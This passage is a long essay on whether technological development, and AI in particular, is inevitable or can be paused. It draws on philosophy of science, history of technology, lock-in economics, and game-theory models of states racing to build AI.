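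In an essay on weapons research, reprinted in the same book, Hacking separates questions from answers in this way. He expects that peace campaigners would have got the same answers as military scientists if they had asked the same questions. But armies and those who fund them influence which questions scientists ask. The US Department of Defense funded the basic research that led to the laser because it wanted a successor to radar and microwave technology. Hacking's rule of thumb, much like Bush's, is that more talent and money bring more discoveries sooner, with some exceptions.

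He also doubts that science offers a fixed set of questions to choose from. What scientists learn now affects what they can conceive later. He argues that in 1870 even the physicist James Clerk Maxwell could not have considered that atoms might have nuclei. Ernest Rutherford discovered the nucleus about forty years later.

Thomas Kuhn, the American historian of science, had a similar idea. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists normally solve puzzles within a shared framework, or paradigm. When enough puzzles resist solution, the community may adopt another framework, with different puzzles. Kuhn thought that science moves away from its earlier difficulties but need not approach any fixed goal. According to Complete Review, a book review site, Hacking graded thinkers on such matters from 1 to 5, with 5 the most constructionist, and gave Kuhn a 5 on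 contingency and himself a 2.

If Kuhn is right, discovery is less likely to follow a fixed course, but that does not mean anyone controls the course it takes. He thought that mature scientific communities are unusually well insulated from public demands, and that this is partly why they solve puzzles so efficiently. Contingency can also come from accidents that nobody controls. *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?* (2013), by Joseph Martin, distinguishes whether a result is contingent from what it is contingent upon. The second question matters more for restraint. A discovery that depends on a grant is easier to prevent than one that was bound to happen, but a discovery that depends on a chance meeting between two chemists is not.

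Scientific realists hold that successful theories are true, or nearly so, and that the things they describe exist. Kinzel reports arguments by Radick and by Howard Sankey that realism does not imply that scientists had to find those things, and Hacking agrees. Even if only one theory is true, people could reach it in many ways, or never reach it. Someone can believe that AI researchers are learning real facts about intelligence without thinking that they had to learn them in this century.

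Hacking's question also leaves out technology. Kinzel notes that Hacking's "results" include theories and experimental facts but not technological applications. Someone who thinks the results of nuclear physics were inevitable can therefore consistently think that nobody had to build the bomb.

### Autonomous technology

Other writers have argued that technology does have a course of its own. In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), Martin Heidegger described modern technology as a way of seeing the world more than a collection of machines. People come to see everything as stock to be ordered and used, so a river with a power station becomes a supplier of water pressure. In a 1955 speech he said that no group of statesmen, scientists or business leaders could brake or direct the progress of history in the atomic age. Yet he denied that this was a fate that compels people. He was describing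 the outlook of a whole civilisation, and he gave no reason why any particular machine must exist. People who see the world as stock can still decide that some of it is too dangerous to use.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made a more specific argument in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. He used "technique" to mean all the methods that people have arrived at by reason and that are the most efficient for their time, in advertising and management as well as engineering. Ellul argued that technique augments itself. Each improvement makes others possible and causes problems that people can solve only with more technique, while thousands of technicians add small advances that nobody planned. He stated two laws, that technical progress within a given civilisation is irreversible and that it grows geometrically. He thought people do not really choose between methods,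 because they automatically adopt whichever is measurably more efficient.

In his foreword to the 1964 American edition, Ellul lists three things that could prove him wrong: a general war, an act of God, or enough people seeing the threat to their freedom and deciding to upset the course of events. The third is a large exception, because the automatic choice he describes happens only while people rank efficiency above everything else, and he left open whether they always would.

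Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, studied this tradition in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and found much ordinary politics in it. Societies adopt one device after another without anyone considering the combined result, which he called drift. Large organisations then shape what people want to suit what the organisations can supply, as when an electricity company encourages its customers to use more. Winner suggested that people could learn how far they depend on a technology by disconnecting it for a while. He thought technology was out of control largely because people had stopped paying attention to it, and that they could change this.

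The American economist Robert Heilbroner came closest to the present argument about AI. His 1967 essay "Do Machines Make History?" gives three kinds of evidence that technology follows a sequence. Several people often invent the same thing at once, inventors almost never leap far ahead of their time, and experts can forecast technical progress fairly well. He attributed the sequence to two constraints, the stock of knowledge and industry's skill in making parts and materials. On his account, a society cannot build hydroelectric plants before it has mastered steam. The dependency tree in the Mechanize essay is essentially the same idea.

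But Heilbroner also wrote that the direction of technical progress responds to social incentives, and he thought determinism was true only of one period of history, which he called one of "high capitalism and low socialism". He thought people lacked control of technology in that period because markets had released the forces of technical change while the institutions that might guide them were still rudimentary.

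Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, gave the idea its most popular modern form in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He calls the interconnected system of machines, software, laws and culture the "technium", and he thinks it has tendencies of its own, much as an organism does. His talk of what technology wants is a metaphor based on the facts that people want things and that inventions have prerequisites. According to Kelly, the general forms of technology are inevitable but their details are not. Somebody was going to invent the light bulb and the internet, but people could decide who would own the internet and how open it would be. He therefore leaves a good deal to choice, as Heilbroner does. He believes that prohibitions only postpone technologies and that people do better to look for good uses for them.

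### Bicycles and centuries

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued against the idea of a technical logic. Their 1984 paper "The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts" tells the history of the bicycle, whose low-wheeled design seems obviously best only in hindsight. In the 1870s the usual bicycle had a huge front wheel. Athletic young men admired it because it was fast and daring, while women and older men thought it dangerous. Pinch and Bijker argue that it was, for practical purposes, a different machine for each group, and that designers had to decide whose problems to solve. When makers introduced the air-filled tyre to reduce vibration, sporting cyclists laughed at it, but they accepted it as an aid to speed after riders using it began to win races.

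The bicycle's history is good evidence that engineering alone does not select a design. It is weaker evidence about whether a technology can be prevented, because none of the groups involved was trying to stop bicycles altogether. In 1993, Winner objected that sociologists who study the groups with a say in a design tend to overlook people who had none, and say little about how the finished technology affects society.

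The political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to reconcile the two camps in "On Technological Determinism" (2015). He observed that critics mostly use the phrase "technological determinism" to dismiss a claim, and proposed using it to name a family of claims that differ in strength and subject. Some concern autonomy, or how far technology develops independently of what people intend, and others concern influence, or how far technology shapes society.

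People often confuse the claim that technology shapes society with the claim that it develops outside human control, but only the second bears on whether people can restrain it. A historian may think that the printing press transformed Europe and also that Europeans could have done without it for another century. Explanations of why technology escapes human control also differ. Heilbroner points to the way each invention depends on earlier ones, Ellul to a habit of preferring efficiency, Winner to inattention, and Dafoe to economic and military competition. Habits and inattention are easier to correct than military rivalry between states.

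Dafoe also argued that determinists and constructivists can both be right, because they study different scales. A historian who follows one firm for ten years sees people argue over designs and sometimes choose badly. One who compares continents over a thousand years hardly notices those arguments, because societies that chose badly have copied their neighbours or lost to them. Thomas Misa noticed in 1988 that historians tend to write like determinists only when their subject is large. Dafoe's theory gives a reason why this pattern might lie in history itself and not only in how historians write about it.

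A pause in AI development would be short by the standards of world history, so evidence about trends over centuries is little help in judging whether it could last ten years. But it would have to cover most of the world, and the history of the bicycle is little help in judging whether many governments can abstain from something together. Small choices are more likely to cancel out when many independent groups make them, but only a handful of companies are at the AI frontier, so one decision can affect the whole field.

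### Popper on future knowledge

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper offered what he considered a refutation of all claims to know the course of history. He was arguing against the "historicists", including Marx, who thought they had found history's laws.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
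3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mainly on its second step. Popper argued that no predictor, whether a person, a machine or a society of them, can predict its own future results. If knowledge really grows, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Alasdair MacIntyre later gave the example of a Stone Age man who predicts that someone will invent the wheel. The man has to explain what a wheel is, and in doing so he invents it.

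The argument applies to anyone who claims to know the order of future discoveries. Barnett and colleagues write that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses, but the later part of that order depends on knowledge that nobody has yet. They could reply that they are predicting a capability, machines that do every human job, and not the knowledge behind it. That is a fair reply, since people predicted powered flight long before anyone understood it, but people also predicted perpetual motion, which is impossible. Without the knowledge, a forecaster cannot be sure that a capability is possible or say what it will cost. There is less doubt that AI is possible than there is for most forecasts, because human brains show that matter can be intelligent.

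Popper's argument also does not prove that the future is open, because a sequence of discoveries could be fixed and still be unknowable. The argument removes the grounds for confidence in a detailed forecast, but the forecast could still be true. Popper also exempted conditional predictions, which state that certain things will happen under certain conditions, such as "If people keep looking, they will find it."

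Opponents of research bans also draw on Popper, arguing that a regulator who can't foresee discoveries can't know which ones to prevent. This objection is serious against a ban on any research that might lead to some future danger, but much weaker against a ban on a specific act. Officials can recognise the enrichment of uranium, or the training of a model with more than a stated amount of computing power, without knowing what anyone will discover next. They may still draw the line in the wrong place, or someone may find an unforeseen way around it, such as a training method that needs less computing power, so such a rule needs regular revision. Popper favoured reform in small steps that people can test and correct, which suits a temporary rule better than a permanent one.

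### The technological completion conjecture

Nick Bostrom's "The Future of Humanity" (2009) presents a conditional version of the claim that technological development is inevitable. His technological completion conjecture is that "if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that technology could possibly provide.

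Bostrom accepted that what people fund affects which capabilities they get sooner and which later. But he thought that as instruments and general understanding improve, a neglected technology becomes easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough or someone arrives at the same capability by another route. This is a stronger argument than the one from simultaneous invention because it also applies to technologies that most people would prefer not to have. If a student can do in a hundred years what takes a billion dollars today, a ban that works now may fail by then.

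Under the conjecture's opening condition, people could stop if they stopped all scientific and technological development. Bostrom also named two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people tried. Or people might never develop some technology that was within reach, even though science in general continued. This second possibility is renunciation, which Bostrom thought unlikely but did not rule out by definition.

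The conjecture also contains no dates. It would hold whether advanced AI arrived in 2030 or in 2300, so it gives no reason to expect a pause to fail. No historical record could refute it either, because a technology that has not been developed might still be developed later. Bostrom himself recommended "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, which makes sense only if people can affect the order in which technologies arrive.

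The conjecture does suggest that a permanent renunciation of AI would get harder to enforce every decade, as chips and methods improved. Supporters of renunciation would have to restrain those improvements as well, or police an activity that more and more people could carry out.

### AI as destiny

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, traced how people came to believe that AI must transform society. They call these people transformationalists, "weak" if they think the transformation probable and "strong" if they think it certain. A central figure is Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who argued in 1993 that accelerating progress, machines that improve themselves, and people's desire to get ahead of their competitors would lead to superhuman intelligence. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, later tried to prove that progress accelerates. He granted that each technology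 grows quickly and then levels off, but claimed that new ones take over soon enough to keep the total growing exponentially.

Forecasts based on curves of this kind have a poor record. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that the curve of technical progress would become vertical by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics who expect growth to level off have done no better. Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, estimated in 2005 that internet use would settle at about 72 per cent, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at around 92 per cent and rising.

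They argue that a strong transformationalist has to be certain of three things: that machine intelligence is possible and people could recognise it, that long-run historical patterns will persist, and that progress will stay exponential. The third requirement is stronger than necessary. Steady progress would also lead to powerful AI if people kept at it, only later, so a determinist can drop the claim of exponential progress and keep most of the conclusion. Their paper still shows that the conclusion depends on a view of history as well as on computer science.

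Fisher and Severini also cite evidence against the curve that started the tradition. Kurzweil's model was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. A 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity halves about every 13 years. They also calculated that each doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The doubling stayed regular enough to look like a law of nature because companies kept spending more to maintain it.

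Fisher and Severini end by warning that if powerful AI does become inevitable, the main reason will be that enough powerful competitors believed it was. This is plausible, but they do not measure the effect, and competitors might race just as hard if they thought powerful AI was only likely. Doubt about inevitability would slow the race only if it made competitors think their rivals might stop.

### Replies to Mechanize

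Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, the most detailed answer to the Mechanize essay, compares that essay's argument to John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided before each person's birth whether they will be saved. Drago, too, has a commercial interest, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to help individuals keep up with automation.

Drago argues that people have often changed the order in which technologies arrive. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for years before either could compete with coal. The United States reached the Moon perhaps decades before any market would have paid for the trip. He counts AI as another example, because Google published the transformer design when secrecy might have earned it more, and OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. He concludes that such choices brought general AI decades closer. That estimate is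 open to dispute, but if it is roughly right, other choices could have left AI decades further away.

Some of Drago's other points are weaker. He says people who believed their cause inevitable would not need to recruit for it, and that Calvin and Marx both acted as though they were wrong. But people can try to hasten an event they think is certain, and Barnett and colleagues say openly that they want to hasten automation. Drago also lists inventions that societies lost or left unused, such as Roman concrete and the wheel, which people in ancient Mexico put on toys but not on carts. A determinist can answer that these gaps closed in the end, or that an invention is of little use before the things it depends on exist. For example, Cornelis Drebbel built a working submarine around 1620, but navies found little use for submarines for more than two centuries.

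*Water Above the Ocean* is openly technodeterminist and holds that the way a society produces goods largely determines what kind of society it is. It answers the Mechanize essay's image of the stream by pointing out that much of the world's water is not at the bottom of a valley, and that some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. Likewise, the Amish still live without much of modern technology. The paper also argues that how a change happens matters even when the change is inevitable. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while Indian independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. This argument accepts Mechanize's claim that automation will eventually come, but still leaves people responsible for how and when it does.

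The determinists' best answer to both critics is that preventing a technology requires more cooperation than speeding it up. Nearly all of Drago's examples are of people who hurried something along, which one rich government or company can do alone. To prevent a technology, everyone capable of building it has to keep abstaining. The Amish can do without cars because nobody else's cars threaten them, but a state that gives up a decisive weapon has to worry about its neighbours. This is a good reply, but it repeats the argument from rivalry, so its force depends on how many parties could build the technology, what each expects the others to do, and whether they can check.

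## Path dependence, momentum and the best time to intervene

Even people with no rivals to fear may find it hard to give up a technology they could once have declined. Economists call a process path-dependent when later outcomes depend on early, sometimes accidental, steps. Historians of technology have noticed something similar in large systems such as electricity grids. If they are right, restraining a technology is fairly easy at first but difficult later.

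### Arthur's model

The economist Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, imagines people choosing, one after another, between two new technologies. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path dependence*, illustrates the model with numbers. Half the people value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, and the other half the reverse. Each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value, because makers learn to improve it or users benefit from sharing a standard. People from the two groups arrive in random order.

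At first everyone picks their favourite. But suppose 80 people have chosen A and 59 have chosen B. A newcomer who naturally prefers B now values A at 16 and B at 15.9, so she chooses A. Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, everyone chooses A and its lead grows with every choice, which economists call lock-in.

On average, about 440 people choose before either technology gets far enough ahead to win. Until then, the lead rises and falls like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. An observer who knew everyone's preferences could predict that one technology would take the market, but not which. If A leads by 10 users only because more of the people who prefer it happened to choose first, it already has about a 74 per cent chance of winning.

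A government that wants B to win could pay people to choose it. The payment each person would need rises with A's lead:

| A's lead in adopters | Payment to someone who naturally prefers A | Payment to someone who naturally prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 50 | 7 | 3 |
| 100 | 12 | 8 |

If the government starts before anyone has chosen, and pays each person just enough to choose B, it spends about 10 units before B can win unaided. If it waits until A leads by 100, it spends about 525. Arthur called timing "all-important" for this reason in an earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). He added that a small subsidy has no effect after lock-in, while a large one may drive out the leading technology.

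The winner may also be the worse technology. In another version of the model, everyone values A at 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and B at 4 plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after her. But if they had all chosen B, everyone after the first 31 people would have been better off. Arthur did not think governments could easily correct this, because nobody knows how good an undeveloped technology will become.

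Arthur's model applies most directly to redirection, because its adopters must choose either A or B. But doing without a technology can also have increasing returns, becoming easier as more people do it. When households buy cars, the bus loses passengers and the service gets worse, so people who might happily have lived without a car in a town full of buses find that they need one.

### Keyboards, railways and reactors

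In 1985 the economic historian Paul David made the typewriter keyboard the best-known example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes had devised the QWERTY layout in the 1870s, partly to stop the typebars of an early machine from jamming. Makers soon abandoned that machine, but typing schools had begun to teach touch typing on its layout. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could hire typists trained on them, and more people learned QWERTY because offices used it. The keyboard that August Dvorak introduced in the 1930s never won more than a small following, though David cited experiments that found it much faster.

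Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was worse. The US Navy had reported that output rose by about 74 per cent after training on the Dvorak keyboard, according to the Library of Congress (2023), but Dvorak was then an efficiency expert in the Navy and had proposed the keyboard himself. Liebowitz and Margolis doubted the experiments behind the large claims. They cited ergonomic studies that put the keyboard's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most, and argued that retraining typists would never pay for itself. The federal government held its own trial in 1956 and kept QWERTY.

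Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis did not answer David's account of how QWERTY won. They suggested that makers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that any did so while the standard was being settled. Both sides may be right, since QWERTY could have won by accident without making typists much slower. The example is therefore good evidence that early events can settle a standard, but not that the resulting standard is much worse than the alternatives.

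In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis objected more generally that markets should rarely settle on a much worse technology, because the owner of a better one, if he can foresee its advantage, can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. This is a good reply to the second version of Arthur's model, in which nobody owns either technology. It is less convincing when nobody knows which technology will turn out better, as is common with new ones.

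People can sometimes reverse lock-in, as they have with railways. More than half of the world's routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because the engineer George Stephenson had used that width on coal tramways near Newcastle. Most engineers have preferred a wider gap. Puffert explains that a railway cannot change its track width without changing its wheels, and that changing either is hard unless neighbouring railways change too. But in 1886 companies across the southern United States agreed on a date and moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days, so that the width almost exactly matched that of tracks in the north.

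*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) applied the theory of lock-in to a technology with higher stakes. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water, called light water, to cool the core and slow the neutrons. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International. But the US Navy had chosen light water for its submarines and paid to develop it. When electricity companies began to buy reactors, light water had a long head start, and each order added to its lead. Many engineers considered light water inferior, and Cowan attributes its dominance largely to this history.

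*Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) claims that light water reactors kept out designs that were both safer and cheaper. This is hard to establish, because nobody built the alternatives in comparable numbers. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, complained in 1953 that reactors on paper are always simple, small and cheap, while reactors under construction are late and expensive.

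Lock-in to the light-water design influenced which kind of reactor utilities bought more than how many they bought. American utilities cancelled scores of reactor orders in the 1970s and 1980s, even though light water remained the dominant design. A technology can therefore be hard to replace with a competing design and still be possible to restrain.

### Hughes on momentum

Thomas Hughes, an American historian of technology, thought that determinists and their critics were describing different stages in a technology's life. People shape a technical system fairly freely while it is young. As it grows, it acquires what he called technological momentum: money tied up in equipment, skills that are useful nowhere else, and organisations whose members want it to continue. From then on, its effect on society is greater than society's effect on it.

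Hughes developed the idea in a 1969 study of the German chemical industry. BASF had learned to make ammonia under very high pressure, and during the First World War it built huge plants to supply the makers of explosives. After the war it still had engineers who understood high-pressure chemistry, so it looked for other uses for their skill and found one in turning coal into petrol. IG Farben, the combine that BASF joined in 1925, spent heavily on the process, but then the price of oil collapsed. IG Farben continued anyway, and in 1933 it signed a contract with Hitler's government that guaranteed it a market. Hughes argued that the momentum of the technology helps explain this agreement.

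Allied bombers wrecked the German synthetic-fuel plants in 1944, and cheap oil later made the process uneconomic in West Germany. Other systems that Hughes studied changed less violently. Alternating current prevailed over Thomas Edison's direct current in the 1890s, but engineers built converters that let the old networks run on power from the new ones. New York's electricity company cut off its last direct-current customers only in 2007. In Britain, hundreds of local electricity suppliers guarded their territories until the First World War exposed how inefficient they were. In 1926, Parliament created a board to build a national grid.

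In *American Genesis* (1989), Hughes suggested that breaking the momentum of a large system takes some combination of contingency, catastrophe and conversion, by which he meant a change in what people believe. The oil embargo of 1973, for example, pushed American carmakers towards smaller cars. A government can't plan a war or an embargo, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to restrain a mature technology by ordinary policy. But when a crisis gave British politicians a reason to pass a law to build the grid, they still needed a workable plan.

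Hughes's idea of momentum explains the past better than it predicts the future. Historians recognise momentum by seeing that a system kept going, and Hughes gave no measure that an observer in 1925 could have used to judge how hard IG Farben would be to stop.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive.

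Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve this. He recommended decisions that people can correct later at low cost. He favored technologies that come in small units, are quick to build and need little capital, and he advised watching for signs of error. By this standard, ten small power stations are better than one giant station that takes ten years to build, even if its electricity would be slightly cheaper.

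Leaded petrol was one of his examples of an entrenched technology. American companies began selling it in 1923 because lead let engines run at higher compression without knocking. Refiners and carmakers then designed their products around it. The United States began to phase it out only in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

The early history of leaded petrol complicates the dilemma, because people saw the danger early and intervened. In 1924 workers making the additive died of lead poisoning, and public-health scientists warned that exhaust fumes could slowly poison the public. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated. After about seven months the committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might be harmful and asked for more research. Sales resumed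 in 1926, and the industry paid for most of the research over the next few decades.

The pause came when stopping was easiest, but it achieved little because seven months was too short to detect slow poisoning and no independent researchers continued the work. A pause in AI development would face the same difficulty. It would help people learn about a danger only if someone used the time to study it and the danger could be studied in existing systems.

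Collingridge's remedy is easier to apply to some decisions about AI than to others. A company can stop a training run at any time and lose only the money it has spent. If it offers a model through its own servers, it can withdraw the model, though customers who rely on it will object. But if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot recall the copies. A government that wanted to preserve its options without slowing research could therefore start by restricting the release of weights.

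### Forecasts that firms work to fulfil

Expectations can lock in a technology before many people use it. Arthur noted that when people choose a standard by guessing what others will choose, even a guess based on little evidence can come true. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie extended this idea to long trends in technical progress. In *Knowing Machines* (1996), he argued that such a trend persists partly because engineers and investors expect it to, and so put money and effort into keeping it going.

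Moore's law fits this description. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed the interval to two years. Once the industry believed him, each chip maker had to plan for the density its competitors would reach by a given date, and suppliers had to have the necessary machines ready by then. From the 1990s, the industry published joint roadmaps setting targets for future generations of chips. Firms expected to lose their customers if they fell behind the forecast, so they spent what was needed to keep up.

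Kevin Kelly draws the opposite conclusion from Moore's law. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, he uses it as an example of trends that "don't waver despite attempts to shift them", which he counts as evidence that the path of technology is inevitable. But the chip industry was trying to keep the trend going, and nobody made a serious attempt to stop it. Its steadiness is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if governments had restricted investment.

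MacKenzie's earlier research gives a better test. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), he described how inertial navigation, which tracks a vehicle's position from its own movements, developed along two paths because its customers wanted different things. Missile designers made it ever more accurate because the armed forces paid for accuracy. Airlines needed only moderate accuracy, so designers working for them made it cheaper and more reliable instead.

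Belief cannot make every forecast come true. Around 2000, Intel expected to sell 10-gigahertz processors within about a decade, but the chips overheated and clock speeds stalled at around 4 gigahertz. MacKenzie's argument therefore implies that such a trend needs investment to continue, but not that investment is enough.

The same is true of the forecasts that guide AI companies. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction errors shrink as its developers use more computing power, data and parameters. The laws don't predict when these improvements will happen. They give companies a reason to buy more computers, and the steady improvement that follows leads investors to pay for still more. If the money stopped, the laws could remain true while progress slowed.

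### The hardware lottery

Deep learning, the method behind today's frontier AI, trains neural networks with many layers. In *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) argues that it became dominant partly by luck. She says a research idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

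Most of the algorithms needed for neural networks existed by the end of the 1980s. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the standard way to train them, in the 1960s and reinvented it twice. But ordinary processors handle instructions largely one after another, while neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. Some engineers built special machines for parallel computing, but without a mass market they could not afford to keep improving them. The popular programming languages of the time, LISP and Prolog, suited a rival approach in which programmers wrote rules of reasoning.

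Graphics processors, which chip makers had developed to draw video game images quickly, provided the solution. Drawing images, like training neural networks, takes many simple calculations in parallel, and in the 2000s researchers began to train the networks on these processors. Hooker illustrates the difference with two experiments on the same image-recognition task. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores, and a year later another team used two cores and four graphics processors.

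If Hooker is right, a lack of suitable hardware delayed deep learning by decades without anyone intending it. This counts against the claim that an invention soon follows once its prerequisites exist, unless the hardware is itself a prerequisite. If it is, the date of the invention depended on how much people were willing to pay for video games, because the chips that deep learning needed were first developed for gaming. Hooker admits that nobody can easily show what would have happened with different hardware. The large collections of labelled images that appeared around 2010 also helped deep learning succeed.

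Success then made deep learning harder to displace. Hooker reports that a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so designers concentrated on calculations that commercial models already used. Researchers found that capsule networks, a different design, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised ones. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the same thing may now be happening with transformers, and that text diffusion, another way of generating language, may lose out for lack of efficient hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful and recommends that researchers write algorithms for chips that do not yet exist, which would give manufacturers a reason to make them.

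Spending on AI has grown enormously. In 2020 Hooker cited an estimate that training GPT-3 cost more than $12 million as evidence that larger models were becoming painfully expensive. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Hooker had also doubted that simply enlarging neural networks would keep improving them, but they have since improved much more than she seems to have expected. That might mean deep learning was the best approach all along, or that any approach would have improved greatly with so much money.

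Investment on this scale gives AI momentum in Hughes's sense. But AI chips become obsolete within a few years, whereas railway tracks and dams last for generations, so companies have to keep spending to stay at the frontier. A limit on new training runs would let businesses keep using the existing models they depend on, though investors who had paid for future improvements would lose money and would probably resist.

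Specialisation makes it harder to redirect AI development, because a new approach has to compete with one that has its own chips, software and trained engineers. But it may make development easier to slow, because developers who rely on a few kinds of scarce chip are easier to supervise than developers who can use any computer.

### What policy can change

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, asks what would happen if history ran again from shortly after the first humans appeared. He borrowed the thought experiment from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who thought that rerunning evolution would produce very different forms of life.

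Clancy thinks path dependence in technology is "probably quite strong". Most inventions combine earlier ones, and there are so many possible combinations that people have explored them haphazardly and incompletely. A few of the options they find get an early lead, often by accident, and then attract most of the effort, as in Arthur's model. But Clancy also gives reasons to think that reruns of technological history would have much in common. Useful technologies may occupy only a small part of the range of possibilities. People can discover the same regularities of nature by many routes, and unlike evolution, inventors can look ahead.

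He concludes that policy can probably greatly affect the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but suspects that the major paradigms would appear eventually. He limits the question to societies where technological improvement is already normal, which he calls "hardly a given". His conclusion is a judgement based on many strands of research, and nobody can test it directly.

For AI, this supports the claim that a technologically advanced civilisation would eventually build machines that learn and reason. Like Bostrom's completion conjecture, it counts against giving up AI permanently but not against pausing it. It does not support the stronger claim by Barnett and colleagues that even the order in which technologies appear is fixed.

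How much policy can change depends on which features of AI count as details. If the paradigm is machine intelligence in general, the details include whether it learns mainly from human writing, whether it acts on its own or only answers questions, and whether people can understand how it reaches its conclusions.

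## Models of rivalry between laboratories and states

People who accept that policy can change when a technology is developed often still argue that each company and state has to build powerful AI because its rivals will. Formal models are useful because they make the assumptions behind this argument explicit, and changing those assumptions can change the result.

### Competition as a filter

Dafoe used the term "military-economic adaptationism" for his account of how competition drives technology. Societies adopt different technologies, and some technologies make a society richer or stronger in war. Societies that lack these technologies either copy them to survive or lose territory and markets to societies that have them. Eventually nearly every remaining society has them, whether or not anyone wanted them.

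Some statistical evidence supports this. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad studied how fast nearly 160 countries adopted twenty technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, over almost 200 years. Countries adopted them faster when power was spread among more states. Milner and Solstad propose that new technologies hurt established industries, which lobby against them, and that governments give in unless a foreign threat makes backwardness dangerous. Stalin described such a danger in 1931, when he told his country that it was 50 or 100 years behind and would "go under" unless it caught up in ten.

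But the same research shows that the pressure varies. Governments that feel safe often hold technologies back, and Milner and Solstad cite an estimate that lobbying accounts for half of the variation in how technologies spread. Their study also covers the adoption of technology rather than its invention. Most countries import their technology, and in 1995 seven countries did about 84 per cent of the world's research and development. A government that copies a neighbour's railways is responding to something that already exists, whereas a pause in frontier AI would have to stop the few countries that could build it first.

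Dafoe's mechanism depends on differences between competitors. If every state gives up a useful weapon, none gains an advantage over the others, so the theory leaves open whether states could abstain together. It also assumes that a technology benefits whoever adopts it. Competition can eliminate a society that adopts a ruinous technology only if more careful societies survive the damage.

### Two states and a risk of catastrophe

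An invented example shows what it would take for two states to both hold back from building a very powerful AI. Each state chooses either to hold back or to race for it. Each cell of the table gives state A's payoff and then state B's, in arbitrary units.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 2, 10 |
| A races | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

If these were the only payoffs, both states would race, because racing yields 10 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 4 instead of 2 if the rival races. Yet each would end up with 4, when each could have had 6 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is what people usually have in mind when they say that competition forces development.

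Now suppose that any race, by one state or both, has a probability p of ending in a catastrophe that gives each state a payoff of −100. A state that races alone then has an expected payoff of 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. Once p exceeds 4/110, about 3.6 per cent, this is less than the 6 it would get if both states held back, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back does best by holding back too.

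A state that expects its rival to race, however, has an expected payoff of 4 − 104p if it joins in and 2 − 102p if it holds back. Joining is better unless catastrophe is certain, because the rival is already exposing everyone to that risk. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, in which both states hold back or both race, and neither state can gain by switching on its own.

Which outcome they reach depends on trust, and the amount of trust they need falls as the danger grows:

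| Risk of catastrophe in a race | How likely the rival's restraint must be for restraint to pay |
|---|---|
| 3% | Restraint never pays |
| 4% | 83% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 8% |

To avoid a race, the states also have to agree roughly about the danger. If A's leaders put the risk at 10 per cent and B's put it at 1 per cent, B will race whatever A does, and A's best reply is to race as well.

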